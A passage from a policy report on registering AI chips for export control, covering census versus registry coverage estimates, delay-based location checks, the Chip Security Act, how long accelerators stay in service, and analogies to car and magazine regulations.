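But governments might need the records suddenly, as in the earlier example of a halt to chip production two years from now. Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the stock starts there and grows 2.5 times a year, it would reach 125 million H100e by the halt. The next table shows how much of that stock would be missing from the registry, assuming five-year chip lives and a census of the remaining chips on the day of the halt. All the figures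 are calculated from these assumptions.

| New-chip registry opens | Missing with no census | Missing with a 90% census | Missing with a 99% census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 19 million H100e | 1.9 million | 0.19 million |
| In one year | 49 million | 4.9 million | 0.49 million |
| On the day of the halt | 125 million | 12.5 million | 1.25 million |

The best argument for this view is that a census that counted 90% of chips on the day of the halt would be more useful than a new-chip registry that had run for two years without a census. If only one were possible, the census would be the better choice, provided the 90% figure could be trusted.

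But governments can do both, and starting the registry early reduces the missing amount by a factor of 6.6 in every column. With a 99% census and no earlier registry, 1.25 million H100e would be missing, enough for twelve sites of 100,000 H100e each. With the same census and a registry that opened today, the missing chips would be enough for about two such sites.

The table also assumes that a census finds the same share of chips whenever it takes place, which probably overstates how many a late census would find. Declaring chips this year would require little more than paperwork from their owner, but declaring them on the day of a halt could mean losing the use of them. The owners who most want to keep running their chips would then have the strongest reason not to declare them.

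## The case for waiting until chips can report on themselves

A false registry entry looks just like a true one. If inspectors cannot tell them apart, governments might do better to wait and start tracking with chips that can prove where they are, or even what they are computing. The trade associations that oppose early tracking mandates come closest to this position, although they worry more about untested technology than about weak records.

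The Supermicro case shows how records can fail. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the accused allegedly sold about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and used a hair dryer to move the stickers from the genuine servers, which went to China, to dummies. An inspector comparing serial numbers with a registry would have found no discrepancy, but a dummy could not have signed a message with a real chip's secret key.

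Detecting the problem might not have required better chips, however. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space it needed for its purchases. Nvidia replies that a startup's growth plan is not a warning sign. If the officials are right, comparing the sales records with OBON's data-center space could have revealed the problem.

### Timing a reply

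In delay-based location verification, a server sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond that passes. The owner can slow the reply but can't speed it up. If the chip is in China, routing its traffic through Singapore doesn't help, because the challenge still has to travel to China and back. Such rerouting easily defeats services that estimate a computer's location from its internet address.

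The servers have to be close to the chips. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds rules out China. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometers from the Chinese border, and a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 5 milliseconds. A server in Singapore would be no use for checking it. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so even a perfectly straight cable between the two cities would take 14 milliseconds there and back. (These are rough calculations from map distances.)

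The chip needs a private key that its owner cannot copy, and software or firmware that signs quickly, since every millisecond of signing time adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. It also needs a network connection, which some secure data centers don't have. Inspectors would have to visit those.

Even a perfect location check says nothing about use. A chip in an approved building could be training a banned model.

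### Measuring use takes longer

Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for calculations, memory accesses and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and an owner can reach them through the firmware. A more secure design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a license and deducts from an allowance of computation. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another design would use the separate guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose for refits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes metering of this kind as "requires R&D" and cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist.

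It also gives the most quoted timetable: 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years until enough chips have the feature. The estimate comes from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues and assumes that leading chip firms do the development. The paper does not define what share of chips counts as "sufficiently widespread". Its introduction extends the same timetable to cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and to limits enforced by the hardware. The timetable does not cover location checks that run as software, so it is a poor reason to postpone them.

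### The clock starts with the first equipped chip

Equipped chips cannot start replacing old ones until a factory ships them, so the development time adds directly to the time that the coverage formulas give. The table's figures are calculated from the formula for random retirement, with d = 0.2, and measure time from the day work on the hardware begins.

| First equipped chip ships | Half / 90% of the stock equipped, growth of 2.5 times a year | Half / 90% equipped, growth of 1.3 times a year |
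|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.6 / 2.1 years | 1.5 / 5.0 years |
| After 18 months | 2.1 / 3.6 years | 3.0 / 6.5 years |
| After 4 years | 4.6 / 6.1 years | 5.5 / 9.0 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every chip shipped has the feature from the first day. In practice, one company might equip one model while the rest of the industry keeps selling older designs. If the equipped share of shipments rose steadily from zero to 100% over two years, this would delay later coverage by about another 1.2 years at the faster growth rate. Equipped chips would then make up 90% of the stock 3.2 years after the first one shipped, compared with about six years at the slower growth rate. The estimate of four years for deployment lies between the two, so it looks reasonable.

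The published ranges add up to 5.5 to 8 years. If chip firms had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, equipped chips would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. According to the paper, governments may not have that long, because the concentration of chip production that makes hardware controls practical will probably weaken over a similar period.

### Which chips already sold can be updated

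Much of the old stock may need only new software to report its location. Data-center operators install Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, themselves. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes how the program uses the chip's security features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate location about as well as other internet services can. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have more features for attestation (signed proof of what a device is and what it is running) than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was still examining options for those two.

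Hopper looks promising because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says working prototypes already run on the H100, a Hopper chip. The case for Ampere is weaker, since it rests only on Nvidia's statement that it was looking into the possibility. Google's chips may need no update. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, cites two sources who say that Alphabet already tracks its TPUs across its data centers. Those chips account for about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

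Growth also shrinks the share of older chips. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity around the end of 2024, and with growth of 2.5 times a year, only about 11% of chips in service would be older than that. Some newer chips are not Blackwells, because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips and other companies sold their own. Still, the chips that no software update could help may already be a small minority.

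Far fewer chips run the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count. The tool was voluntary until Nvidia introduced its requirement for some overseas cloud providers in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data.

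An owner also has to install the program and leave it running. So the software, like a refit, can make cooperative owners' chips easier to check, but it covers few of the chips that a census would miss.

The legacy problem is much larger for secure measurement of use. No accelerator sold so far has the tamper-resistant hardware, so every chip now in service, and every chip shipped before the hardware is ready, would need a refit or a replacement.

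### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal, would not wait for new hardware. In early December 2026 it had not passed but was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final wording was not yet public, so the details below come from the version that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

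That version covers data-center AI chips already subject to export controls and similar products. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any such chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the act became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. Commerce could accept regular audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or delay-based checks through software or firmware, so the mechanism need not be electronic. The text does not direct Commerce to require remote off switches or location checks that need physical changes to the chip.

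Whether the act applies to a chip depends on when the chip moves, not when it was made. An H100 made in 2023 would need a mechanism if its owner exported it in 2028, or sold it to a new user in the same foreign country. The main requirement would never apply to it if it stayed with the same user in a Malaysian data center. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so although five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, the act would apply only to the part they send abroad.

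Abroad, then, coverage would depend on turnover, with some help from resales. If owners transfer a fraction r of old chips each year and comply with the rule when they do, r joins the growth and retirement rates in the formula:

**coverage = 1 − e^(−(g + d + r)t)**

Resales would bring the 90% point forward by only about a month, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year, d = 0.2 and the invented 5% resale rate used earlier.

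The text also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and lets it demand the information it needs from sellers. This record would be close to a registry for chips abroad. The power in effect applies to chips that someone "has exported", so it might include those that left the country before the act, but the text is unclear on this.

Stronger mechanisms would come later. Commerce would have two years to assess them and could take two more to require them, so if the act passed in December 2026, they might not be required until December 2030. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill of May 2025 set shorter deadlines, 180 days for the basic mechanisms and one year for the assessment. That bill also required Commerce to act where the newer text only allows it to. Rehman, who claims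 no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

### Why industry calls mandates premature

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. In its letter, the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Trade associations also wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a tool at global scale without first deploying it.

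Nvidia objected publicly in 2025 on security grounds, saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). It also had commercial reasons to worry, because foreign customers might prefer a rival's chip that doesn't report to anyone. Republic World reports that American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors, which Nvidia denies having built.

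The claim that tracking is infeasible is now harder to defend. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill and once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence overseas is stronger evidence than Foster's recollection. Software experts have also addressed the concern about backdoors, saying that Nvidia could build location checks without weakening its products' security. Moreover, a program that owners knowingly install is not secret.

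Cost seems a weak objection to keeping records. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional staff. The office expects that companies outside the licensing system would have the required information readily available. It does not estimate what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, so that cost could be large.

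Industry has a stronger argument when it says the technology is untested. Running a program on 100,000 GPUs whose owners want it there is quite different from stopping a smuggler who controls the server, so governments have good reason not to rely on location software alone. But a registry of new chips can begin with factory lists and sales reports, which require none of the disputed technology.

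### Records first, technical checks later

Location checks work better with a registry. If a chip stops replying, an inspector can investigate only with a record of the chip and who last had it. Governments that waited for self-reporting chips would still have to build a registry.

Several proposals therefore start with records and add technical checks later, as Belfield's four-phase plan does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology, then agree on a more trustworthy design. Meanwhile, the body would register factories, data centers and AI chips, including chips without the new hardware. Rehman wants Congress to make Commerce's optional record compulsory, partly because the record could later help governments verify a treaty.

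The formulas give an estimate of how much the early records would add. With growth of 2.5 times a year and d = 0.2, if the first equipped chips shipped after 18 months, about 94% of the stock would be equipped four years from now. Governments that had waited would have no record of the other 6%, while those that had registered new chips from the start would be missing about 1% of the stock. If development took the full four years, governments that had waited would have no chips registered by then, while those that had registered them from the start would have nearly 99%.

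## How long AI chips stay in service

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from two to eight years, mostly because people measure different things. Accountants choose how many years to spread the chip's price over, and engineers count breakdowns. Investors ask when a chip stops earning enough to justify buying it, and AI researchers look at when developers stop using it to train the largest models. For a registry, the relevant measure is service life, the time from a chip's first use until someone scraps it or switches it off for good, because an inspector may have to find the chip at any point in that period.

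No large owner seems to publish how many accelerators it scraps, or at what age. Estimates of service life therefore have to rely on the other four measures, and a chip can stay in service longer than at least three of them suggest.

### How quickly companies write chips off

When a company buys an expensive machine, it spreads the price over the machine's expected life in its accounts, and each year's share is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciation is $10,000 a year if the company expects the chip to last four years, and $5,000 a year if it expects the same chip to last eight.

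Most of the big owners use a service life of five or six years. Amazon (2026) and Microsoft (2026) give their figures in their latest annual reports, Meta (2025) announced its figure with its 2024 results, and TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest cloud computing firms want to make millions* reports Alphabet's. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has used six years since 2023. These figures cover servers and usually networking equipment too, so they are not specific to accelerators.

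| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised to 6 in 2023 |
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Cut from 6 to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised to 6 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most equipment in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 for most equipment in 2022 |

In January 2025, Amazon shortened the depreciation schedule for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon had extended its schedule from five years to six in January 2024, then returned to five for some servers, citing faster technical progress, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". This added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation for 2025, while Meta's change cut its depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Microsoft's 2026 change from 15 years to 25 applies to data center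 and office buildings rather than servers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

The investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies in late 2025 of stretching their depreciation schedules to inflate their profits. He called the practice a common fraud and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, he believes the hardware's real economic life is closer to two or three years.

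Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen them last and stay in heavy use for that long. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders that his company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years. All three companies have an obvious interest in the answer. Cooper (2026), who has less of an interest, is also unpersuaded by Burry in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. A company that assumes too long a life will have to report the cost it left out later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

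Cooper also explains why Amazon and Meta could both be right. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so it depends on the company's plans as well as the hardware. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should depreciate them over three years to their expected resale price. In that case, the short accounting life is a sign that the servers will have a second owner.

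The dispute matters less for a registry than one might expect from the sums involved, because if Burry is right, the companies have earned less than they reported but have just as many chips running. Rajgopal warns investors that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong, so an accounting error would not show that the chips had left service. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as expecting to use GPUs "for a while" after Meta has fully written them off.

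Amazon actually retired equipment ahead of schedule, which is better evidence of short service lives. But Cooper doesn't say how much of that equipment was AI hardware, or whether Amazon scrapped or sold it.

### Interrupted runs and dead chips

People who argue that AI chips wear out quickly often quote a failure rate of 9% a year. The number goes back to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on how it trained its Llama 3 language models. Meta's engineers ran 16,384 H100s together and logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. They put 148 of these down to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. To get a yearly failure rate, commentators add the two, divide by the number of chips and scale up from 54 days to 365:

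(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1% a year

This assumes that every interruption permanently disabled a different chip, which Meta did not report. In a large training run the chips work in step, so when one stops responding, the rest have to wait. The operators then restart from the last saved copy of the model, usually after swapping out the suspect server. The faulty GPU may need to be reset, repaired or sent back to its maker, and can then return to service. One faulty GPU can also stop the run several times before anyone traces the fault. Meta's software handled most of the interruptions automatically, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

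A count of the chips that staff replaced is more useful than the rate people derive from Meta's report. At the American supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff replaced about 0.45% of chips a year, one-twentieth of that rate. This figure comes from a single site, and other owners may run their chips harder, so the rate for the industry could well be higher.

Even 9% wouldn't wear out the stock very fast. If 9% of the surviving chips died every year, 62% would still work after five years, and it would take more than seven years to lose half of them. At 0.45%, about 98% would still work after five years. (These figures are arithmetic and assume that the failure rate stays the same as the chips age, which it may not.)

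Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, according to a note from the research firm Alpine Macro cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma 2025). Nobody outside Google knows how many others of that age it has thrown away. But if chips stay in service for only three years, or even five, the main reason must be that owners switch off chips that still work, not that the hardware breaks.

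### When an old chip stops earning its keep

An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because switching it off won't recover the purchase price. Estimates of "economic life" are often shorter because they also require the chip to earn back its price.

For example, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Research Affiliates that AI hardware loses its value over about three years. Chris Brightman, a partner there, calculates that an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34%. But his definition of economic life counts depreciation and the cost of capital as costs. The two returns imply that the chip's book value is about $26,000 in year two and $13,000 in year four,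 a loss of nearly $7,000 a year. If the year-four costs include that loss, the chip still brings in more cash than it takes to run, so its owner is better off keeping it in service despite the negative return.

Brightman also estimates that only about a third of the companies' AI spending adds capacity, while the rest replaces what has become obsolete. That may be a fair description of spending, but two-thirds of new chips can't be replacing scrapped ones if computing capacity grows as fast as Epoch AI estimates. When capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, replacements can make up at most 30% of the new capacity (1 ÷ 3.3), even if owners scrap every old chip.

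Rents are a better guide because they show what people will pay to use an existing chip. For a while they fell steeply. According to Mihir Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP), the price of an hour on an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8 to $2.10 by December 17, 2025. By then, an hour on an A100, the previous generation, cost $1.35.

But early in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40%, and attributed the rise to a surge in demand for AI models. On November 3, 2026, the average price on Akash Network, an online marketplace for computing power, was $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $1.49 for an A100. Prices on one marketplace aren't strictly comparable with the index that Kshirsagar used, so they don't measure the size of the recovery, but they do suggest that A100s have held their value over the past year. In October 2026 Zuckerberg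 said that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, though he isn't a neutral source, since he heads a company that owns many of them.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices across 75 providers. The median hourly price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and the H100, rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and customers may not be paying the posted prices.

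CoreWeave offers some evidence that customers do pay for older chips. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC in November 2025 that all of its A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ran out, another customer immediately rented them for 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily to buy GPUs, so he had reason to reassure lenders and investors. But he made these claims before the 2026 shortage, when rents were still low.

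### What it costs to keep an A100

Rents could fall to roughly the cost of electricity before owners switched their chips off. Scher and Thiergart's rule of thumb is that a megawatt powers roughly 1,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip costs 10 cents an hour to power. An A100 uses less power, but we assume the same hourly cost.

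Space costs more than power. Zuckerberg puts the price of data-center capacity at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt, which Feeley takes to include buildings and power equipment. That is $15,000 for the chip's kilowatt, or 31 cents an hour if the owner spreads it over 5.5 years, a short time for a building. Power and space together cost 41 cents an hour, compared with a rent of $1.49. The difference has to cover staff, networking, idle hours and any marketplace fee. Even if the A100 were rented only half the time, it would bring in about 75 cents an hour on average.

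Kshirsagar probably overstates the fall in rents by writing that they have dropped to running costs plus a small margin, unless the costs other than power and space are very large. Kshirsagar argues more convincingly that in data centers with no spare power, the real cost of an old chip is the income a newer chip could earn from the same electricity.

As a rough example of that choice, suppose a new accelerator costs $40,000 and uses two kilowatts, as much as the two old chips it replaces. Spread over five years, its price is 91 cents an hour. Sarı's median rent for the latest chips is $5.45 an hour, which leaves the owner $4.54 after the purchase price. Electricity costs about the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

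| Using the same two kilowatts | Income per hour |
|---|---|
| Two A100s | $2.98 |
| One new accelerator, after its purchase price | $4.54 |
| Two H100s | $5.46 |

On these numbers, an owner short of power should replace the A100s and keep the H100s. The calculation leaves out interest and idle time, and Sarı's group of latest chips includes some quite different models, so small changes could reverse either result. An A100 also draws less than a kilowatt, which would narrow the gap. Still, the calculation helps explain why an owner might remove a chip from a building while it earns more than its running costs. If a buyer with spare power exists, the owner would do better to sell the A100s than to scrap them.

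### Who would buy a used chip

When critics asked about short chip lifespans, an Nvidia spokesperson said there is a second-hand market in which chips move from training to inference (running finished models for users) and then to general scientific computing.

Kshirsagar doubts that this market is big enough. Nvidia's data-center business was already bringing in more than $115 billion a year, and demand for old chips had not grown with it. Each new generation also arrives before the last one has found buyers, and makes it cheaper to rent a better chip. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Buyers of used H100s also need power, cooling and skilled operators, and the companies that have all this are largely the ones with old chips to sell.

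Events in 2026 went against his expectation that H100s would become uneconomical once Nvidia's much more efficient Blackwell chips were available in large numbers. Blackwell already made up most of Nvidia's sales by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and H100 rents have risen since. They could still fall. Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts, so one good year for sellers doesn't show that the prediction was wrong.

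Alpine Macro gives a more lasting reason to keep old chips in use. Inference can often run on older hardware, because an owner can use more chips in place of better ones. Better software has also made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The A100 has less than a third of the H100's peak speed but rents for more than half the price. Memory may be part of the reason, since the larger version of the A100 has the same 80 gigabytes as an H100, and inference often depends more on memory than on peak speed.

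Some buyers don't need a data center. Ma mentions a Yardeni Research note on networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities. The firm couldn't tell how many GPUs are in these networks, so the number may be very small.

Kshirsagar himself expects companies to find buyers for their old chips, but at prices too low to justify writing the chips off over five or six years. Those prices would hurt the companies' shareholders but wouldn't shorten the chips' lives. Low prices could also be worse for a registry's managers than high ones, because more people could afford used chips. Alpine Macro expects the black market to keep supplying China with chips it can't buy legally, and some of those could be used chips from American companies.

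### How long a chip trains the largest models

Epoch AI has measured how long developers keep using each chip design to train frontier models, meaning models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. It counts from the design's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the median is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for seven older designs is 2.6 years, so chips seem to be staying in frontier use longer than they used to.

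It is hard to tell when a chip design's time at the frontier is over. Epoch AI assumes it is over if developers haven't used the design for a frontier model in seven months, because 95% of the gaps between frontier models on the same chip have been shorter. This rule excludes 2 of the 14 designs in the data because developers may still be using them. Excluding them probably makes the median time at the frontier slightly too short, because the designs that have been there longest are the most likely to still be in use there.

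Other weaknesses bias the estimate in different directions. Developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lives slightly too long. Epoch AI also doesn't know which chips trained nine models that could affect the result. The greatest weakness is that the sample has only five designs. The median is the value for the middle one, so a single late model trained on A100s could change it.

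Frontier life is also a poor guide to how long an individual chip stays in service, or even how long it is used at the frontier, because it is measured from the design's release and many buyers get their chips much later. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020 but was still selling it in 2023. If developers stopped using A100s for the largest models about four years after release, a chip delivered in 2023 could be used for those models for only about a year, and it would be odd to scrap it then.

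Developers use older chips for longer on smaller models. When Epoch AI widened the analysis to all the models it considers notable, it found one chip design still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median in the wider analysis was only 2.1 years because it included chips that few developers adopted.

Chips that are no longer among the most advanced can still matter to inspectors. By peak 8-bit speed, about 51 A100s, which might fill seven servers, equal 16 H100 equivalents (H100e), the threshold in the 2025 treaty draft.

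### Four to seven years

An average service life of three years now looks too short. A100 sales were falling by September 2023, so most A100s are more than three years old, yet they still rent for $1.49 an hour. The H100s that Nvidia delivered in 2023 are reaching the same age, and demand for them is strong. If three years were typical, owners would by now have scrapped most A100s and many of the early H100s, which is inconsistent with both the rental prices and CoreWeave's bookings.

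Eight years looks too long as an average, even though some of Google's TPUs have lasted that long. Google designs the chips, writes their software and owns the data centers, so it can find uses for old hardware more easily than most owners can. The comparison of A100s with new accelerators also suggests that an owner who is short of power may already want to replace chips that are four or five years old.

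That leaves an average life of about four to seven years, most likely five or six. Epoch AI's working assumption for Nvidia's chips is a little shorter, at three to six years. If owners retire chips at random, an average life of four years corresponds to a retirement rate of d = 0.25, and seven years to d = 0.14. The rate of 0.2 used in the earlier examples corresponds to five years.

The evidence for this range comes from a shortage, when owners have strong reasons to keep old chips running. If demand for AI fell, rents could drop below running costs and average lives could move toward four years or less. But a slump would also leave data centers with spare power, which would remove one of the main reasons to replace a working chip. Owners would also put some of the chips they switched off into storage and bring them back when rents recovered.

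The average is also a poor guide to when the last chips will leave service. Those chips are likely to be ones that large companies have written off and sold, because a buyer who paid very little for a chip can afford to run it after a big cloud company would have retired it. They may also be the hardest to find. A government should plan to search for legacy chips for well over seven years, especially if it has no record of who bought them.

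## Whether exempting old goods keeps them in use longer

The estimate of four to seven years assumes that owners treat legacy chips as they would without a registry. But once a registry records every new chip, legacy chips are the only ones that someone can own without appearing in it. If some buyers will pay extra for that, owners may keep or sell chips they would otherwise have scrapped, which would make turnover take longer than the formulas predict.

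### Why old cars stay on the road

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht described how emissions standards for new cars can keep older, dirtier ones in use. The standards make new cars more expensive, so some people buy a used car instead or keep the one they have, which makes used cars more valuable. Owners usually scrap a car when a repair would cost more than the repaired car is worth. If a repair costs $1,200 and the repaired car would be worth $1,000, the owner scraps it. If the standards raise that value to $1,500, the owner pays for the repair and the car stays on the road.

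Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, and Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) estimated its size in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*. They used data on registrations and prices of used cars in the United States to study what happened when the price of gasoline changed. Expensive gasoline lowers the resale value of a car that uses a lot of fuel more than that of an economical one, so they could see how scrapping responds to value. They found that if a used car's value rises by 1%, the rate at which owners scrap such cars falls by about 0.7% (an elasticity of −0.7).

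They then put this figure into a model of fuel economy standards, where changes in the used-car market eliminated 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings. An earlier version of the paper, which NBER's *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2013) summarizes, gave a range of 13% to 23%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but in both versions the standards still achieve most of the expected savings.

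### How long a new safety feature takes to spread

A rule that covers only new goods can work slowly even without a strong Gruenspecht effect, as car safety features show. The United States has required electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, on new light vehicles since September 2011, and rear cameras since May 2018. Neither rule applies to older cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimates when 95% of registered vehicles will have each feature.

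The method resembles the coverage formulas. The institute, which studies insurance data, matches each model's features to vehicle registrations. It assumes that new-vehicle sales will grow by 0.7% a year, and it removes old vehicles at the rates seen over the past 30 years, adjusted for a slow decline in scrapping. It then uses a statistical curve to project each feature's future spread from its past spread.

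| Feature | Required on new vehicles from | Share of registered vehicles in 2023 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2018 | 57% | 2040 |

In the forecasts, coverage reaches 95% 22 or 23 years after the rule, even though some vehicles already had each feature when the rule began. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reported that stability control took 16 years from its introduction in 1995 to reach a quarter of registered vehicles, so about 25% already had it when the requirement began. The figures for stability control include cars on which it was optional, so they are somewhat too high. The share without it then fell from about 75% to 20% in 12 years, or roughly 10% a year. With the stock of chips growing 2.5-fold each year and a retirement rate of d = 0.2, the unregistered share would fall by 67% a year.

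Most of that difference comes from growth. Sales of new cars barely increase from year to year, so the share of old cars falls mainly as they wear out. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council. If the stock of AI chips stopped growing and chips were retired at the same rate as now, the unregistered share would fall by only 18% a year, which is still faster than for cars but much closer to their rate.

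The forecasts have been fairly accurate over short periods. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, from the related Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, predicted that 24% of vehicles would have automatic front braking in 2023, and the later estimate for that year was 28%. The last few percent are much harder to predict. The Highway Loss Data Institute notes that no feature has yet reached every registered vehicle and that some features may never do so, because people keep old cars as collectables.

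These figures don't measure the Gruenspecht effect itself. American owners have been scrapping cars more slowly for 30 years, but the change is small and could have many causes. The institute also found that cars with stability control stay on the road longer than cars without it, so the feature spreads faster. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest withholding firmware updates from owners who break the rules. If suppliers withheld updates from unregistered chips, registered chips might similarly stay in use longer than unregistered ones.

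### Magazines made before the ban

Firearm magazines are a closer comparison for cases where a buyer specifically wants the exempted goods. In September 1994 the United States banned ammunition magazines holding more than 10 rounds, along with certain semiautomatic guns that the law called assault weapons. The ban lasted ten years, and people could still own and sell guns and magazines made before it began.

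*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) evaluated the ban's results for the Justice Department. Industry sources estimated that the country had 25 million or more large magazines in 1995. Importers brought in another 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000, which was legal as long as they certified that the magazines predated the ban. The authorities had trouble checking whether they did. So the exempted stock may have grown for several years after the ban, although nobody knows how many magazines owners threw away.

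The researchers tracked prices using 1,277 advertisements for handgun magazines from 1992 to 1998, adjusting for inflation, capacity, gun make and seller. The magazines cost about 2.3 times as much in 1995 as in 1993, and still cost nearly 80% more in 1998. Prices for rifle magazines also jumped in 1994 but were back to roughly their earlier level by 1998, perhaps because imports and military surplus had added to the supply. An exemption can therefore raise the price of old goods for years, but it doesn't always.

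The researchers also used police records to see whether criminals had stopped using the magazines. In Baltimore, 14.0% of the guns that police linked to violent crimes in 1993 had large magazines, compared with 13.7% in 2002 and 2003. The later figure is based on only 104 guns with such magazines, so there could have been a modest decline that the researchers couldn't detect. Among all guns that the Baltimore police recovered, the share did fall, from 13.5% to 10.3%. In Anchorage, large magazines became more common among crime guns after the ban. Koper and colleagues think violent criminals probably kept using large magazines because the exempted stock was so huge.

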